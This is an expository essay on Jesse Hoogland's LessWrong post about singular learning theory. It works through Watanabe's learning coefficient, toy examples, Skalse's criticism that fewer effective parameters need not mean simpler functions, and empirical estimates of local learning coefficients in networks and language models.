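# Jesse Hoogland's "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" and singular learning theory

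## The post's claim and the mathematics behind it

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it as data arrive. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions, and set it out in a 2009 textbook, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, posted on 18 January 2023, presented the theory to readers of LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hoogland wrote the post in SERI MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger as mentor.

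The post addresses an old puzzle about why neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on new data from the same source as their training data. A modern network has far more weights, the numbers that training adjusts, than its training data would seem to justify. Classical statistics leads one to expect that such an overparameterized model will memorize its data and fail on anything new. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels and found that the networks fit the labels perfectly, which showed that they can memorize. The same networks generalize when trained on the real labels, so a lack of capacity to memorize can't be the reason they do well on new images.

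Hoogland's readers usually explained why neural networks generalize by appealing to flat basins. The loss (the error that training reduces) can be pictured as height over the space of all possible weights. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot in a sharp basin but hardly at all in a flat one, so a network that settles in a flat basin should also cope better with the small change from old data to new. Hoogland objects that the basins are really valleys, with floors along which the loss stays exactly constant. Moving along the floor changes the weights but not what the network computes, so that direction doesn't count as an effective parameter. The network therefore has far fewer effective parameters than weights.

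Hoogland summarizes the argument as the chain "Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization". A singularity is a point where the set of lowest-loss weights is not smooth, such as a crossing or a cusp. The two-way arrows make this a strong claim, and later sections test its links. Watanabe's theorems address the first link, between singularities and parameters, and connect it to better generalization without involving simple functions.

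### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

Let q be the true distribution of the data, p(x|w) the prediction of a network with weights w, and φ(w) a prior distribution over weights. After n samples, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the updated distribution:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

Lₙ(w) is the ordinary training loss, the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the samples. As n grows, it approaches a constant plus the population loss K(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p(x|w). K(w) measures how much worse the network's predictions are, on average, than those of the true distribution q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The simplest version of the theory assumes that K(w) = 0 for some w, which Hoogland concedes is never true of real networks.

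The central quantity is the free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw.

The integral is the probability that the model as a whole, averaged over its prior, gave to the data. A Bayesian who has to choose between two architectures takes the one with the lower free energy. The integral is almost never computable, so statisticians approximate it, most often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

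Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n,

where w₀ is the best-fitting setting and d the number of parameters. The first term charges for misfit and the second for complexity.

The d/2 comes from approximating the loss near w₀ by a quadratic, which makes the integrand a Gaussian whose width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n. In d dimensions, the Gaussian's volume is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n. The steepness of the quadratic affects only the term ½ log det H, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. That term does not grow with n, so the BIC drops it.

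Liam Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (2023), works through this derivation and shows that it fails when H is not invertible, because the Gaussian integral then does not exist. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the bump never narrows, no matter how much data there is. The determinant of H is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Practitioners sometimes add a small number to the Hessian to make it invertible. Hoogland mocks this at some length in his post because it hides the directions that matter. Kurumadani (2026) still opens a paper on three-layer networks by explaining that the classical criteria do not apply to them directly.

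Watanabe's replacement keeps the shape of the formula:

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which the post calls the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is a positive whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model, where different weights always give different predictions, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the BIC. In general, λ is at most d/2.

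The definition of λ is geometric. Take all the weights with K(w) below some small tolerance ε and measure the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, that volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

for some constant c. A smaller λ means that more volume is left at any small tolerance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a reading in terms of information: λ is roughly the number of extra bits one needs to specify the weights when one halves an already small error.

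An informal argument shows why the same λ appears in the free energy. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above, so the integral is about V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives the two complexity terms. The hard part of Watanabe's proof is showing that every analytic K obeys such a law, and that the random gap between training loss and population loss doesn't invalidate the result. For the first, Watanabe uses Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which supplies new coordinates u in which K is a single product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for smallest.

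### Four losses in two parameters

Small cases make the definition concrete and reveal a problem with the post's explanation. Each row below gives a population loss in two parameters, a and b, both confined to a bounded region.

| K(a, b) | Where K = 0 | Area where K < ε, up to constants | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a single point | ε | 1 | 1 |
| a² | a straight line | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
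| a²b² | two lines that cross | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| (b² − a³)² | a curve with a cusp | ε^(5/12) | 5/12 | 1 |

The first region is a disc of radius √ε, and λ is d/2, as in any regular model. The second region is a strip of width 2√ε because b has no effect.

The third is a cross whose arms taper away from the center. In the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, its area is exactly 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). Along an arm, away from the crossing, the loss looks like the second case, with λ = 1/2. At the crossing λ is still 1/2, but the area gains a logarithmic factor. The Hessian at the crossing is all zeros, so using its rank as the number of effective parameters gives zero, which Carroll rightly calls ridiculous for a model that plainly does something.

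Along the smooth part of the curve, the region is again a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. At the cusp, the strip widens into a patch that reaches about ε^(1/6) in the a direction and ε^(1/4) in the b direction, so its area scales as ε^(5/12). At a tolerance of one in a trillion, that makes the region about ten times larger than the smooth exponent alone would. As ε shrinks, the part of the region with the smallest exponent contributes most of the volume, so the learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest value found at any point of the minimum set, here 5/12.

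A straight line of minima, which has no singularities, was enough to produce the big drop in λ from 1 to 1/2. The crossing left λ unchanged, and the cusp lowered it by another 1/12. Hoogland's statement that the singularities of the minimum-loss sets "determine generalization performance" is therefore too strong as a general claim, because flat directions lower λ by themselves and a singular point sometimes lowers it further. Mathematicians use this fact when they calculate λ. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) obtains upper bounds on the learning coefficient from smooth points of the solution set, where the calculation is easier. λ is also lower when the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. Lau and colleagues give the example a²b⁴, which has λ = 1/4. The value is the same all along the line b = 0.

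Later papers mostly discuss degeneracy, meaning any direction in which the weights can move with little or no change in the loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hoogland, shows the redundant-parameter valley and the crossing in separate pictures and attributes the leading term to degeneracy in general.

Special points can matter even though the truth will almost never sit exactly on one, as an exercise in Zach Furman's *Singular learning theory* (2024) shows. The model is a bell curve of fixed width whose mean is w³. If the true w is 0, the population loss is w⁶/2 and λ = 1/6; for any other true w, λ = 1/2. If the true w is 0.1 and ε is 0.0001, the scale that about 10,000 samples can resolve, the acceptable values of w run from about −0.24 to 0.25, nearly the same interval as for a true w of 0. At that sample size the model behaves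 as if it were at the singular point, and the larger exponent appears only with much more data.

### From free energy to error on new data

The step from λ to generalization is short. Divide the probability a Bayesian model gives to n + 1 samples by the probability it gives to the first n, and the result is the probability it gave to the last sample after seeing the others. Take minus the logarithm, and the increase in free energy from one more sample turns out to be the model's loss on that sample. Now average over possible data. The misfit term grows by the unavoidable loss, which even the truth would incur. The complexity term grows by

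λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

That is the expected excess error. (Subtracting approximate formulas like this is not always legitimate, and Watanabe proves the result separately. A multiplicity above 1 adds a smaller correction.)

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and a learning coefficient λ of 50. After 10,000 samples, its excess error is 50/10,000 = 0.005. A regular model of the same size has λ = 500 and an error of 0.05, and would need 100,000 samples to do as well. The first model behaves like a regular model with only 100 parameters, in the sense that both have the same excess error after the same number of samples.

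This error is for a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible setting of the weights, weighted by the posterior, as Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, explained in the interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Nobody can compute this average for a real network. Practitioners instead train one network by stochastic gradient descent and test that one. Whether λ/n is informative about that network's error is a separate question, which Hoogland names as his post's biggest source of doubt.

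In practice, one cannot determine λ from a network's design alone, because it also depends on the true distribution. Hoogland wrote in 2023 that theorists were still working on networks with a single hidden layer. Three years later, Kurumadani was deriving upper bounds on λ for three-layer networks. These bounds match the known exact value when the input is one-dimensional.

### Which symmetries do the work

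Flat directions come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't change the function the network computes. Hoogland distinguishes symmetries that the architecture guarantees at every setting of the weights from symmetries that appear only at some settings.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, belongs to the first group. It produces extra copies of the same solution but no flat direction, and a fixed number of copies multiplies the volume by a constant, which doesn't change λ. Rescaling is a continuous symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones gives the same function. This creates only one flat direction per unit. A unit with 100 inputs, a bias and one output has 102 weights, and rescaling lowers its contribution to λ from 51 to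 50.5 at best. A one percent reduction that is available to every solution explains very little about why networks end up with good ones.

If that unit's outgoing weight is zero, the unit is dead, and its 101 incoming weights can take any values without effect. If the true function can be represented without the unit, the unit's share of λ, taken on its own, is 1/2. The same happens with a single neuron that computes a·tanh(bx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. If the true output is zero, the population loss near the origin is proportional to a²b², the crossing from the table, and λ = 1/2. If the true function requires the neuron, the data determine both weights and λ = 1. Two neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights also cancel, though neither is dead.

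This is why the post treats the symmetries that exist only at some weights as the most important. They let one architecture act as a small model in some regions of weight space and a large one in others, and Hoogland describes learning as a kind of internal selection among these models. Murfet draws the same distinction and calls the symmetries that exist at all weights boring, though he considers "symmetry" only a first approximation and prefers to speak of degeneracy.

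The selection follows from applying the free energy formula to each region. Murfet gives the example of a loss that looks like a sum of ten squares near its global minimum and a sum of eight near a slightly worse minimum, so the learning coefficients are 5 and 4. Suppose the loss per sample is 0.01 higher at the worse minimum. That minimum still has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than log n, which holds up to about n = 650 samples. Beyond that, the posterior shifts to the more accurate and more complex solution. The Bayesian learner therefore uses additional parameters only when the data justify them, without anyone having to choose a smaller network in advance.

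Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) disputes the further claim that solutions with low λ are simple functions in a sense people already cared about.

### Flat basins and weight decay

The post opens with an attack on flat basins but partly retracts it near the end. Hoogland writes, "I do expect small eigenvalues to be a useful proxy" for how well specific models generalize, "less than zeros, but not nothing". The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along its principal directions. The concession seems right because, in the Gaussian picture, a direction with curvature h has a posterior width of about 1/√(nh), so curvature well below 1/n can't be distinguished from zero without more data. With 10,000 samples and a curvature of 0.00001, for example, the width is about 3, which is effectively flat for most weights.

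The criticism is still right that curvature is a poor basis for a theory. In the limit of large n, curvature affects only a constant in the free energy, while λ multiplies log n. Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterized, since the ReLU rescaling can make a minimum look much sharper without changing the function. By contrast, Lau and colleagues prove that the learning coefficient around a given setting of the weights stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth.

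A reader of the post raised a more awkward objection. Most training uses weight decay (L2 regularization), which penalizes large weights. Moving along a valley floor usually changes the size of the weights, so with the penalty added, the floor is no longer exactly flat. The reader had checked this on a small tanh network, where the Hessian's zero eigenvalues at the minimum disappeared once the penalty was added. Since weight decay tends to improve generalization, the reader asked whether this falsified the theory.

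Hoogland agreed that regularization breaks such symmetries, but replied that it only bends the valleys and that the singularities of the unpenalized landscape should still have a large effect. He added that regularization doesn't affect flat directions that come from the truth rather than the architecture. Taken literally, this last claim is doubtful, because in the dead-neuron case the penalty selects zero for the idle incoming weights, just as it fixes the scale of a working ReLU unit.

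A better defense starts from how the penalty scales with the number of data points, n. A penalty whose total size stays fixed as n grows is a Bayesian prior, and it leaves λ unchanged as long as the prior gives some weight to the minimum set, which is the subject of another of Furman's exercises. If the penalty instead adds a fixed amount to the average loss, its total grows with n, and it removes the degeneracy in the limit. If its coefficient is c, though, the minimum set still looks flat while n is well below 1/c. The reader's experiment used this second kind of penalty, so the reader had a point on the strict mathematics.

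The experimental evidence leans the other way. Lau and colleagues estimated local learning coefficients for ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR10, and found lower estimates with stronger L2 regularization. Nobody knows the true values for such a network, so only comparisons between runs are meaningful. One would expect lower estimates here, because a penalty that pushes weights toward zero also pushes them toward the region where neurons die and weights stop affecting the output.

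## Whether fewer effective parameters means a simpler function

No theorem supports the middle step of Hoogland's argument, from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalize, criticized this step in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepts Watanabe's theorems and thinks that a low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects that the theory gives no reason why it should.

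Skalse starts from the premise that understanding how a learner generalizes requires understanding its inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. With enough data, the bias stops mattering because the data rule out nearly every bad function. The puzzle is why networks generalize from smaller data sets. When a network with 500,000 parameters is trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, many more of the functions that fit those images fail on new digits than succeed, yet training usually finds one that succeeds.

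His next premise is that a Bayesian learner's bias depends only on its prior over weights and its parameter–function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. This is nearly true by definition, since together they give every function a probability before any data arrive. The last premise is that SLT abstracts away from both, and Skalse concludes that SLT can't explain generalization. He adds that a guarantee of low error relative to the learner's implicit prior is of little use unless that prior also suits the problems people expect to face.

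The last premise is wrong as worded. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the map, so anyone who calculates it has to take the map into account. But Skalse's argument needs only a weaker premise. Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets certain smoothness conditions, including maps that give complicated functions a low λ. The theorems alone therefore can't explain why neural networks end up with simple functions, though calculating λ for a particular architecture still might.

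### A quartic with fifteen parameters

Skalse illustrates the point with a machine that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The machine fits a polynomial in which the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of 5 − k parameters. It is trained on a single data point, (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant is the simplest of these, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. He expects the machine to generalize worse than an ordinary polynomial fit.

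Hoogland does not calculate λ, and a direct calculation gives a different answer. Suppose the outputs have normally distributed noise of fixed variance and the inputs take at least five different values, enough to distinguish the five powers. Near its minimum, the population loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the contributions to λ add up. Every coefficient contributes 1/2, whether its true value is 1 or 0. Its multiplicity is 1 if the true value is 1, and equals the number of parameters in the product if the true value is 0. (With two parameters, this second case is the crossing a²b².) The overall multiplicity is 1 plus the total amount by which the separate multiplicities exceed 1.

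| True function | Parameters in its coefficient | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |

So λ is the same for all five, and in fact for every quartic the machine can represent. It also equals the λ of an ordinary quartic with five free coefficients, which means that to leading order the ten extra parameters do no harm. Skalse is right about the direction of the bias, but it appears only in the multiplicity. The volume of parameters that nearly compute x⁴ exceeds the volume that nearly compute 1 by a factor that grows like (log n)⁴ if "nearly" means within 1/n. Going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies that factor by about 16. (Skalse first posted the formula with the order of the products reversed, and swapped it after a reader objected. In that version the multiplicities are 11 for the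 constant and 7 for x⁴, so they favor the constant.)

λ is even less informative with Skalse's actual data set. If every input is 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, which has to equal 1. At least one coefficient must then be nonzero, and changing any of the parameters multiplied to form it changes the sum. The set of solutions is therefore smooth everywhere, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. The machine is still biased toward x⁴, for a simpler reason. If each parameter comes from a standard normal distribution, the typical size (geometric mean) of the x⁴ coefficient is 0.53, while that of the constant term, a product of five such parameters, is 0.04. This bias comes from the prior and the map from parameters to functions, which Skalse said to examine.

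A reader of Hoogland's post raised the same difficulty with a simpler example. Three points determine a quadratic, but infinitely many quartics pass through them. The reader asked whether this makes the quartic degenerate, with no more effective parameters than the quadratic. If so, the theory would seem to predict, implausibly, that the two generalize equally well.

The quartic is degenerate on the training loss because it has five coefficients and the three points fix only three combinations of them. It is not degenerate on the population loss, because different quartics take different values between those points, and fresh data would reveal the difference. Its λ is therefore 5/2, compared with 3/2 for the quadratic. If the truth is a quadratic, the theory predicts lower error for the quadratic model, as the reader expected.

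Hoogland replied that the difference between the two kinds of redundancy matters little in practice, since both lower the effective dimension. That seems mistaken. Generalization needs explaining because weights that agree on the training data can compute different functions elsewhere, a problem that doesn't arise for weights that compute the same function everywhere.

### A machine that finds the constant harder

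Skalse's general point doesn't depend on his example. Take

f(x) = a + (1 − b³)x²

with the same kind of noise and with inputs for which x² varies. If the truth is a constant, b has to be 1. The loss then rises quadratically in both parameters, and λ = 1. If the truth is a constant plus x², b has to be 0. The loss now rises only with the sixth power of b, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. After 1,000 samples the expected excess error is about 0.001 for the constant and 0.00067 for the more complicated function. Every assumption of the theory holds, and the lower λ belongs to the function that most people would call less simple.

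The example is contrived, but it shows that the link between fewer effective parameters and a simpler function depends on how people build networks. In this machine, the x² term is present when b has no influence, and removing it takes a well-chosen b. In an ordinary network, a dead unit contributes nothing to the output, so the function that needs the fewest working units tends to be one that people also find simple.

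### The replies

Daniel Murfet granted straight away that someone could build a model in which x² has a lower λ than the zero function. The learning coefficient, he wrote, measures the cost of refining a nearly correct setting of the weights within a given model. It doesn't measure how complicated a function is in itself. He then split the puzzle into two questions:

- (i) How can overparameterized models generalize at all, when criteria like the BIC count every parameter against them?
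- (ii) Why do neural networks, among all such models, generalize well on the data people actually have?

Hoogland thinks SLT comes close to settling (i), subject to doubts about large-sample limits and gradient descent. The polynomial machine supports this, since counting its parameters would triple the complexity penalty, while using λ does not. He makes no such claim about (ii). An answer would have to include something specific to neural networks, and in 2023 such results covered only small tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units.

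Murfet still sees progress on (ii). The expected error of one setting drawn at random from the posterior is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to individual samples varies across the posterior. The question becomes why neural networks on natural data have low values of all three, and Murfet said that he didn't know much about that.

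Skalse replied that (ii) was exactly his criticism. He called the reduction to λ and ν relevant and non-trivial, though he expected more from studying the map directly. He didn't find (i) very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian learns despite giving some probability to every computable hypothesis. That argument seems incomplete. It explains why a flexible model can still learn, but unlike λ/n, it gives no way to work out how much data a given flexible model will need.

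The two also largely agreed about how SLT had been publicized. Murfet called the title of Hoogland's post "clickbaity" but defended the article as more careful than its title. He had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed that SLT had resolved (ii), and he accepted that the way its proponents wrote about generalization had misled some readers. Similar wording was still appearing in September 2025, when the AI safety organization FAR.AI published Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* with a summary stating that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

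Hoogland's defense was that the polynomial machine has the wrong kind of symmetry. Its parameters can trade off against each other at every setting, for instance by doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃, whereas the interesting symmetries of networks exist only at some settings. His example is a ReLU network with one input, whose graph is a line with kinks. If two neighboring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears from the function and its position can move freely until it reaches the next kink, so the function with fewer kinks has more freedom in its weights. He also argued that λ should be judged relative to the highest value in the model class. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, likewise depends on the programming language, and people compare values within one language.

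The calculation above supports him on Skalse's example. The trade-offs that exist everywhere account for the whole drop in λ from 15/2 to 5/2, and relative λ is the same for every function. But his reply doesn't apply to the repaired machine, because that machine's degeneracy exists only at b = 0 and its relative λ ranks the two functions in the wrong order. Skalse answered that simpler functions probably do have more local degeneracy in neural networks, and that one can choose a parameterization in which they don't. Both statements look right, but they don't settle (ii).

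Another commenter argued more directly. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four. The spare unit can be idle in many ways, so the best solutions have a lower λ than they would if the true function needed all four. Data from a small network are therefore easier to learn. Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the bias of networks matches the world. The commenter said it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Skalse replied that the two assumptions are equivalent if networks favor functions that small networks can compute, which he thought easy enough to grant. If so, the argument does connect λ to a kind of simplicity, the number of units a function needs, but it leaves open why the world should be simple in that sense.

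### A bias in the parameter–function map

In Skalse's alternative explanation, randomly chosen weights give a function f with probability very roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, so simple functions take up exponentially more of weight space. Training then resembles picking at random among the weights that fit the data, which is a claim about gradient descent that needs separate evidence. He says that assuming low λ goes with simplicity would fix the SLT explanation, but that a map from weights to functions that is biased toward simple functions already explains generalization without SLT.

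A commenter objected that this leaves the bias itself unexplained. You can describe a function by describing the map and then saying which part of weight space to look in. Each bit halves the space, so a function that fills 1/1,024 of it takes 10 bits beyond the description of the map. A very complex function therefore can't fill much of the space. But this holds for any map that is easy to describe, including polynomials, and it sets only an upper limit on how much of the space a function can fill, so a simple function may also fill almost none of it. Feedforward networks have such blind spots, such as functions that a short program computes by running a loop. Why networks have fewer harmful blind spots than other models is still an open question, which is (ii) again.

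Polynomials are also less clearly bad learners than Skalse assumed. Another commenter pointed out that in many polynomial regression tasks, adding higher powers keeps improving the predictions even after the polynomial fits the training data perfectly.

The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests. By the volume law, specifying the weights that match a function to within ε takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus smaller terms. At a tolerance of one in a million, increasing λ by 1 adds about 20 bits. Skalse's account concerns the whole volume, including the constant terms that λ leaves out. With little data, those terms can determine the outcome, as they did with his single data point.

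Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) builds on this connection. It bounds a Bayesian network's total prediction error by the sum of the error of any reference setting of the weights, the bits needed to specify that setting to a chosen precision, and an allowance for the imprecision. The bound doesn't require training and test data to come from the same source. It too holds for any map, and Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. Bushnaq leaves open which architectures do have a prior like the one over programs, even for transformers that write out their reasoning.

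### What VC dimension already handles

Another reader of Hoogland's post asked why SLT was needed, given that classical learning theory already has a measure that ignores redundant parameters, the VC dimension. A model's VC dimension is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way, so two settings of the weights that compute the same function count once. Defenders of SLT in the thread agreed that the complaint about counting parameters applies to the BIC but not to VC theory.

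VC theory has a different problem: its guarantees cover the worst case. If a network can fit every two-way labeling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. The standard guarantee of coming within 5 percentage points of the best achievable error then requires on the order of 50,000/0.05², or 20 million, images, though real networks do well with far fewer.

The reader also thought it a weakness that λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, and argued that anyone with enough samples to estimate λ could test the network on them instead. Hoogland called this dependence a strength. The random-label experiments support his view, because a number that depends only on the architecture can't explain why the same network generalizes on real labels but not on random ones. But the reader's practical point still holds for new data from the same source.

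### Compression in language models

Simplicity can be defined without relying on intuition, as the length of the shortest description. Urdshals and colleagues proved a theorem about two-part codes, in which a sender and a receiver share a model and a finite list of distributions. The sender first names one distribution from the list, then sends the data in a code based on it. With a finer list, naming a distribution takes more bits, but fewer are wasted on the data. If the true distribution is in the model, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by the complexity terms of the free energy, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term.

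Skalse's objection applies to this theorem too. The code assigns short codewords to distributions that fill a large volume of weight space. The paper describes this as simplicity by the model's "own implicit bias". For the machine with the b³ term and a million samples, the leading term is about 20 bits for the constant function and 13 bits for the constant plus x².

The argument extends informally to compressing the weights. Keeping the added loss below ε should take about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, λ = 50 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 1 bit per weight, compared with about 10 for a regular model.

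The team tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved during training, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to progressively fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. These numbers fell close to a straight line when plotted against the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), with R² of at least 0.98 over the stretches of training chosen for the fits. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a looser relationship, which flattened out late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too jagged to compare.

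The fit is weaker evidence than it seems from the figure of 0.98. In most of the models the LLC rises smoothly during training, and the number of levels looks much the same plotted against training step as against the LLC. Any other quantity that grew steadily would also correlate well with the number of levels. According to the informal argument, the logarithm of the number of levels should be proportional to λ, but the straight lines are fitted to the number itself. The LLC estimates are also only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which the paper lists among its unsolved problems. Still, the fit is some evidence that the estimates track how precisely a large network's weights have to be set.

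None of this bears much on (ii), because the experiments compare checkpoints of the same networks on the same data and include no other kind of overparameterized model. They do complicate Hoogland's chain of reasoning, because language models get better at predicting text over most of training, and here the LLC rose as they improved. The free energy formula allows for this, since more data can justify a more complex solution, but then fewer effective parameters go with better generalization only among solutions that fit the data about equally well.

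## Whether the theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, but practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps that each lower the loss on a random batch of data. This mismatch is the source of Hoogland's main doubt in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. He isn't convinced that networks do Bayesian inference at all, though he thinks someone may find a way to apply the theory to any process that lowers free energy.

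Hoogland is less worried about two other gaps in the theory. He writes that extending it to data the network can't represent exactly is not too hard for models that meet a technical condition, but nobody knows what happens for other models. He also hopes theorists can relate the Bayesian generalization error to the test error that practitioners measure.

Hoogland dismisses the objection that the results hold only as n, the number of samples, goes to infinity. He replies that a few trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models train on) are much closer to infinity than to zero, and that physicists have long had success with such limits. That seems too hasty, because n has to be large relative to the terms that the formula leaves out, and those can grow with the size of the network.

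### How regions of weight space compete

As in Murfet's example of ten squares against eight, each region of weight space has its own free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

L is the loss at the region's best solution, and the constant c contains all terms that grow more slowly than log n, including one for how much of the prior the region covers. A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F). *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to predict which region holds most of the posterior at a given n.

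Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. If the constants are equal, the second becomes more probable once 0.01n exceeds 8 log n, at about n = 7,100. The odds shift abruptly, from about 80 to 1 in favor of the simpler solution at 6,600 samples to about 90 to 1 against it at 7,600.

More data therefore favors more complex solutions, which is easy to miss in Hoogland's post. Hoogland mainly argues that networks generalize by finding solutions with low λ, but one caption describes the relevant singularity as getting "progressively simpler with more data". In the post's terms, a simpler singularity has a higher λ and goes with a more complex function. The caption is compatible with the main argument because a low λ is decisive only when solutions fit about equally well.

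The constants matter more than one would expect from the notation. If a difference of 100 in the constants counts against the complex solution, the crossover in the example moves from 7,100 samples to about 17,800. The effect is much larger when two solutions fit equally well. If their λ differs by 8 and their constants differ by 80 in the opposite direction, the solution with the lower λ wins only when log n exceeds 10, which takes about 22,000 samples. If the constants differ by 160, it takes about 485 million.

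### Estimating λ around trained weights

Most of the evidence depends on estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Take the trained weights w* and record their training loss.
2. Start a random walk at w*. Each step moves downhill on a random batch of data, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the weights back toward w* with a strength γ.
3. Discard the early part of the walk and average the training loss over the rest.
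4. Subtract the loss at w* from this average and multiply by n/log n.

If the walk works as intended, it samples weights from a posterior in which the log-likelihood is divided by log n and γ keeps the weights near the starting point. Ignoring the effect of γ, the volume law implies that the average loss of these samples is λ log n/n above the minimum. Multiplying this average rise by n/log n gives λ. With 10,000 samples of data, the multiplier is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.046 gives an estimate of 50.

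Several things can bias the estimate. A walk that is too short doesn't fully explore the flat directions, and steps that are too large distort the distribution. If w* isn't a minimum, as in the middle of training, the walk can find lower losses, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues also use the same data to find w* and to measure the loss around it, though they saw no harm from this in their experiments. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the choice of scale matters too, because the learning coefficient of a neighborhood is the smallest value at any point inside it, so a larger neighborhood can give a lower value.

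The tether has a subtler effect. When the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h should add 1/2 to λ, but it adds only

(1/2) · h / (h + γ log n/n)

to the estimate. A direction that is merely shallow therefore counts for almost nothing, just like one that is exactly flat. A low estimate doesn't show that the network has the exact degeneracies that the theorems concern.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how large this effect may be. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 samples, with inputs confined to intervals such as −0.5 to 0.5. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and no redundancy, so λ should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, and fell further as the interval narrowed. One likely reason is that high powers of x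 are nearly zero on these intervals. For example, 0.5¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰, so the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ can change enormously without a measurable effect. Also, 500 samples fix at most 500 combinations of coefficients, which caps the estimate at 250, while the theoretical value for degree 1,000 is about 500. Lakkapragada's own explanation is that different polynomials coincide on a short interval, which is impossible because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

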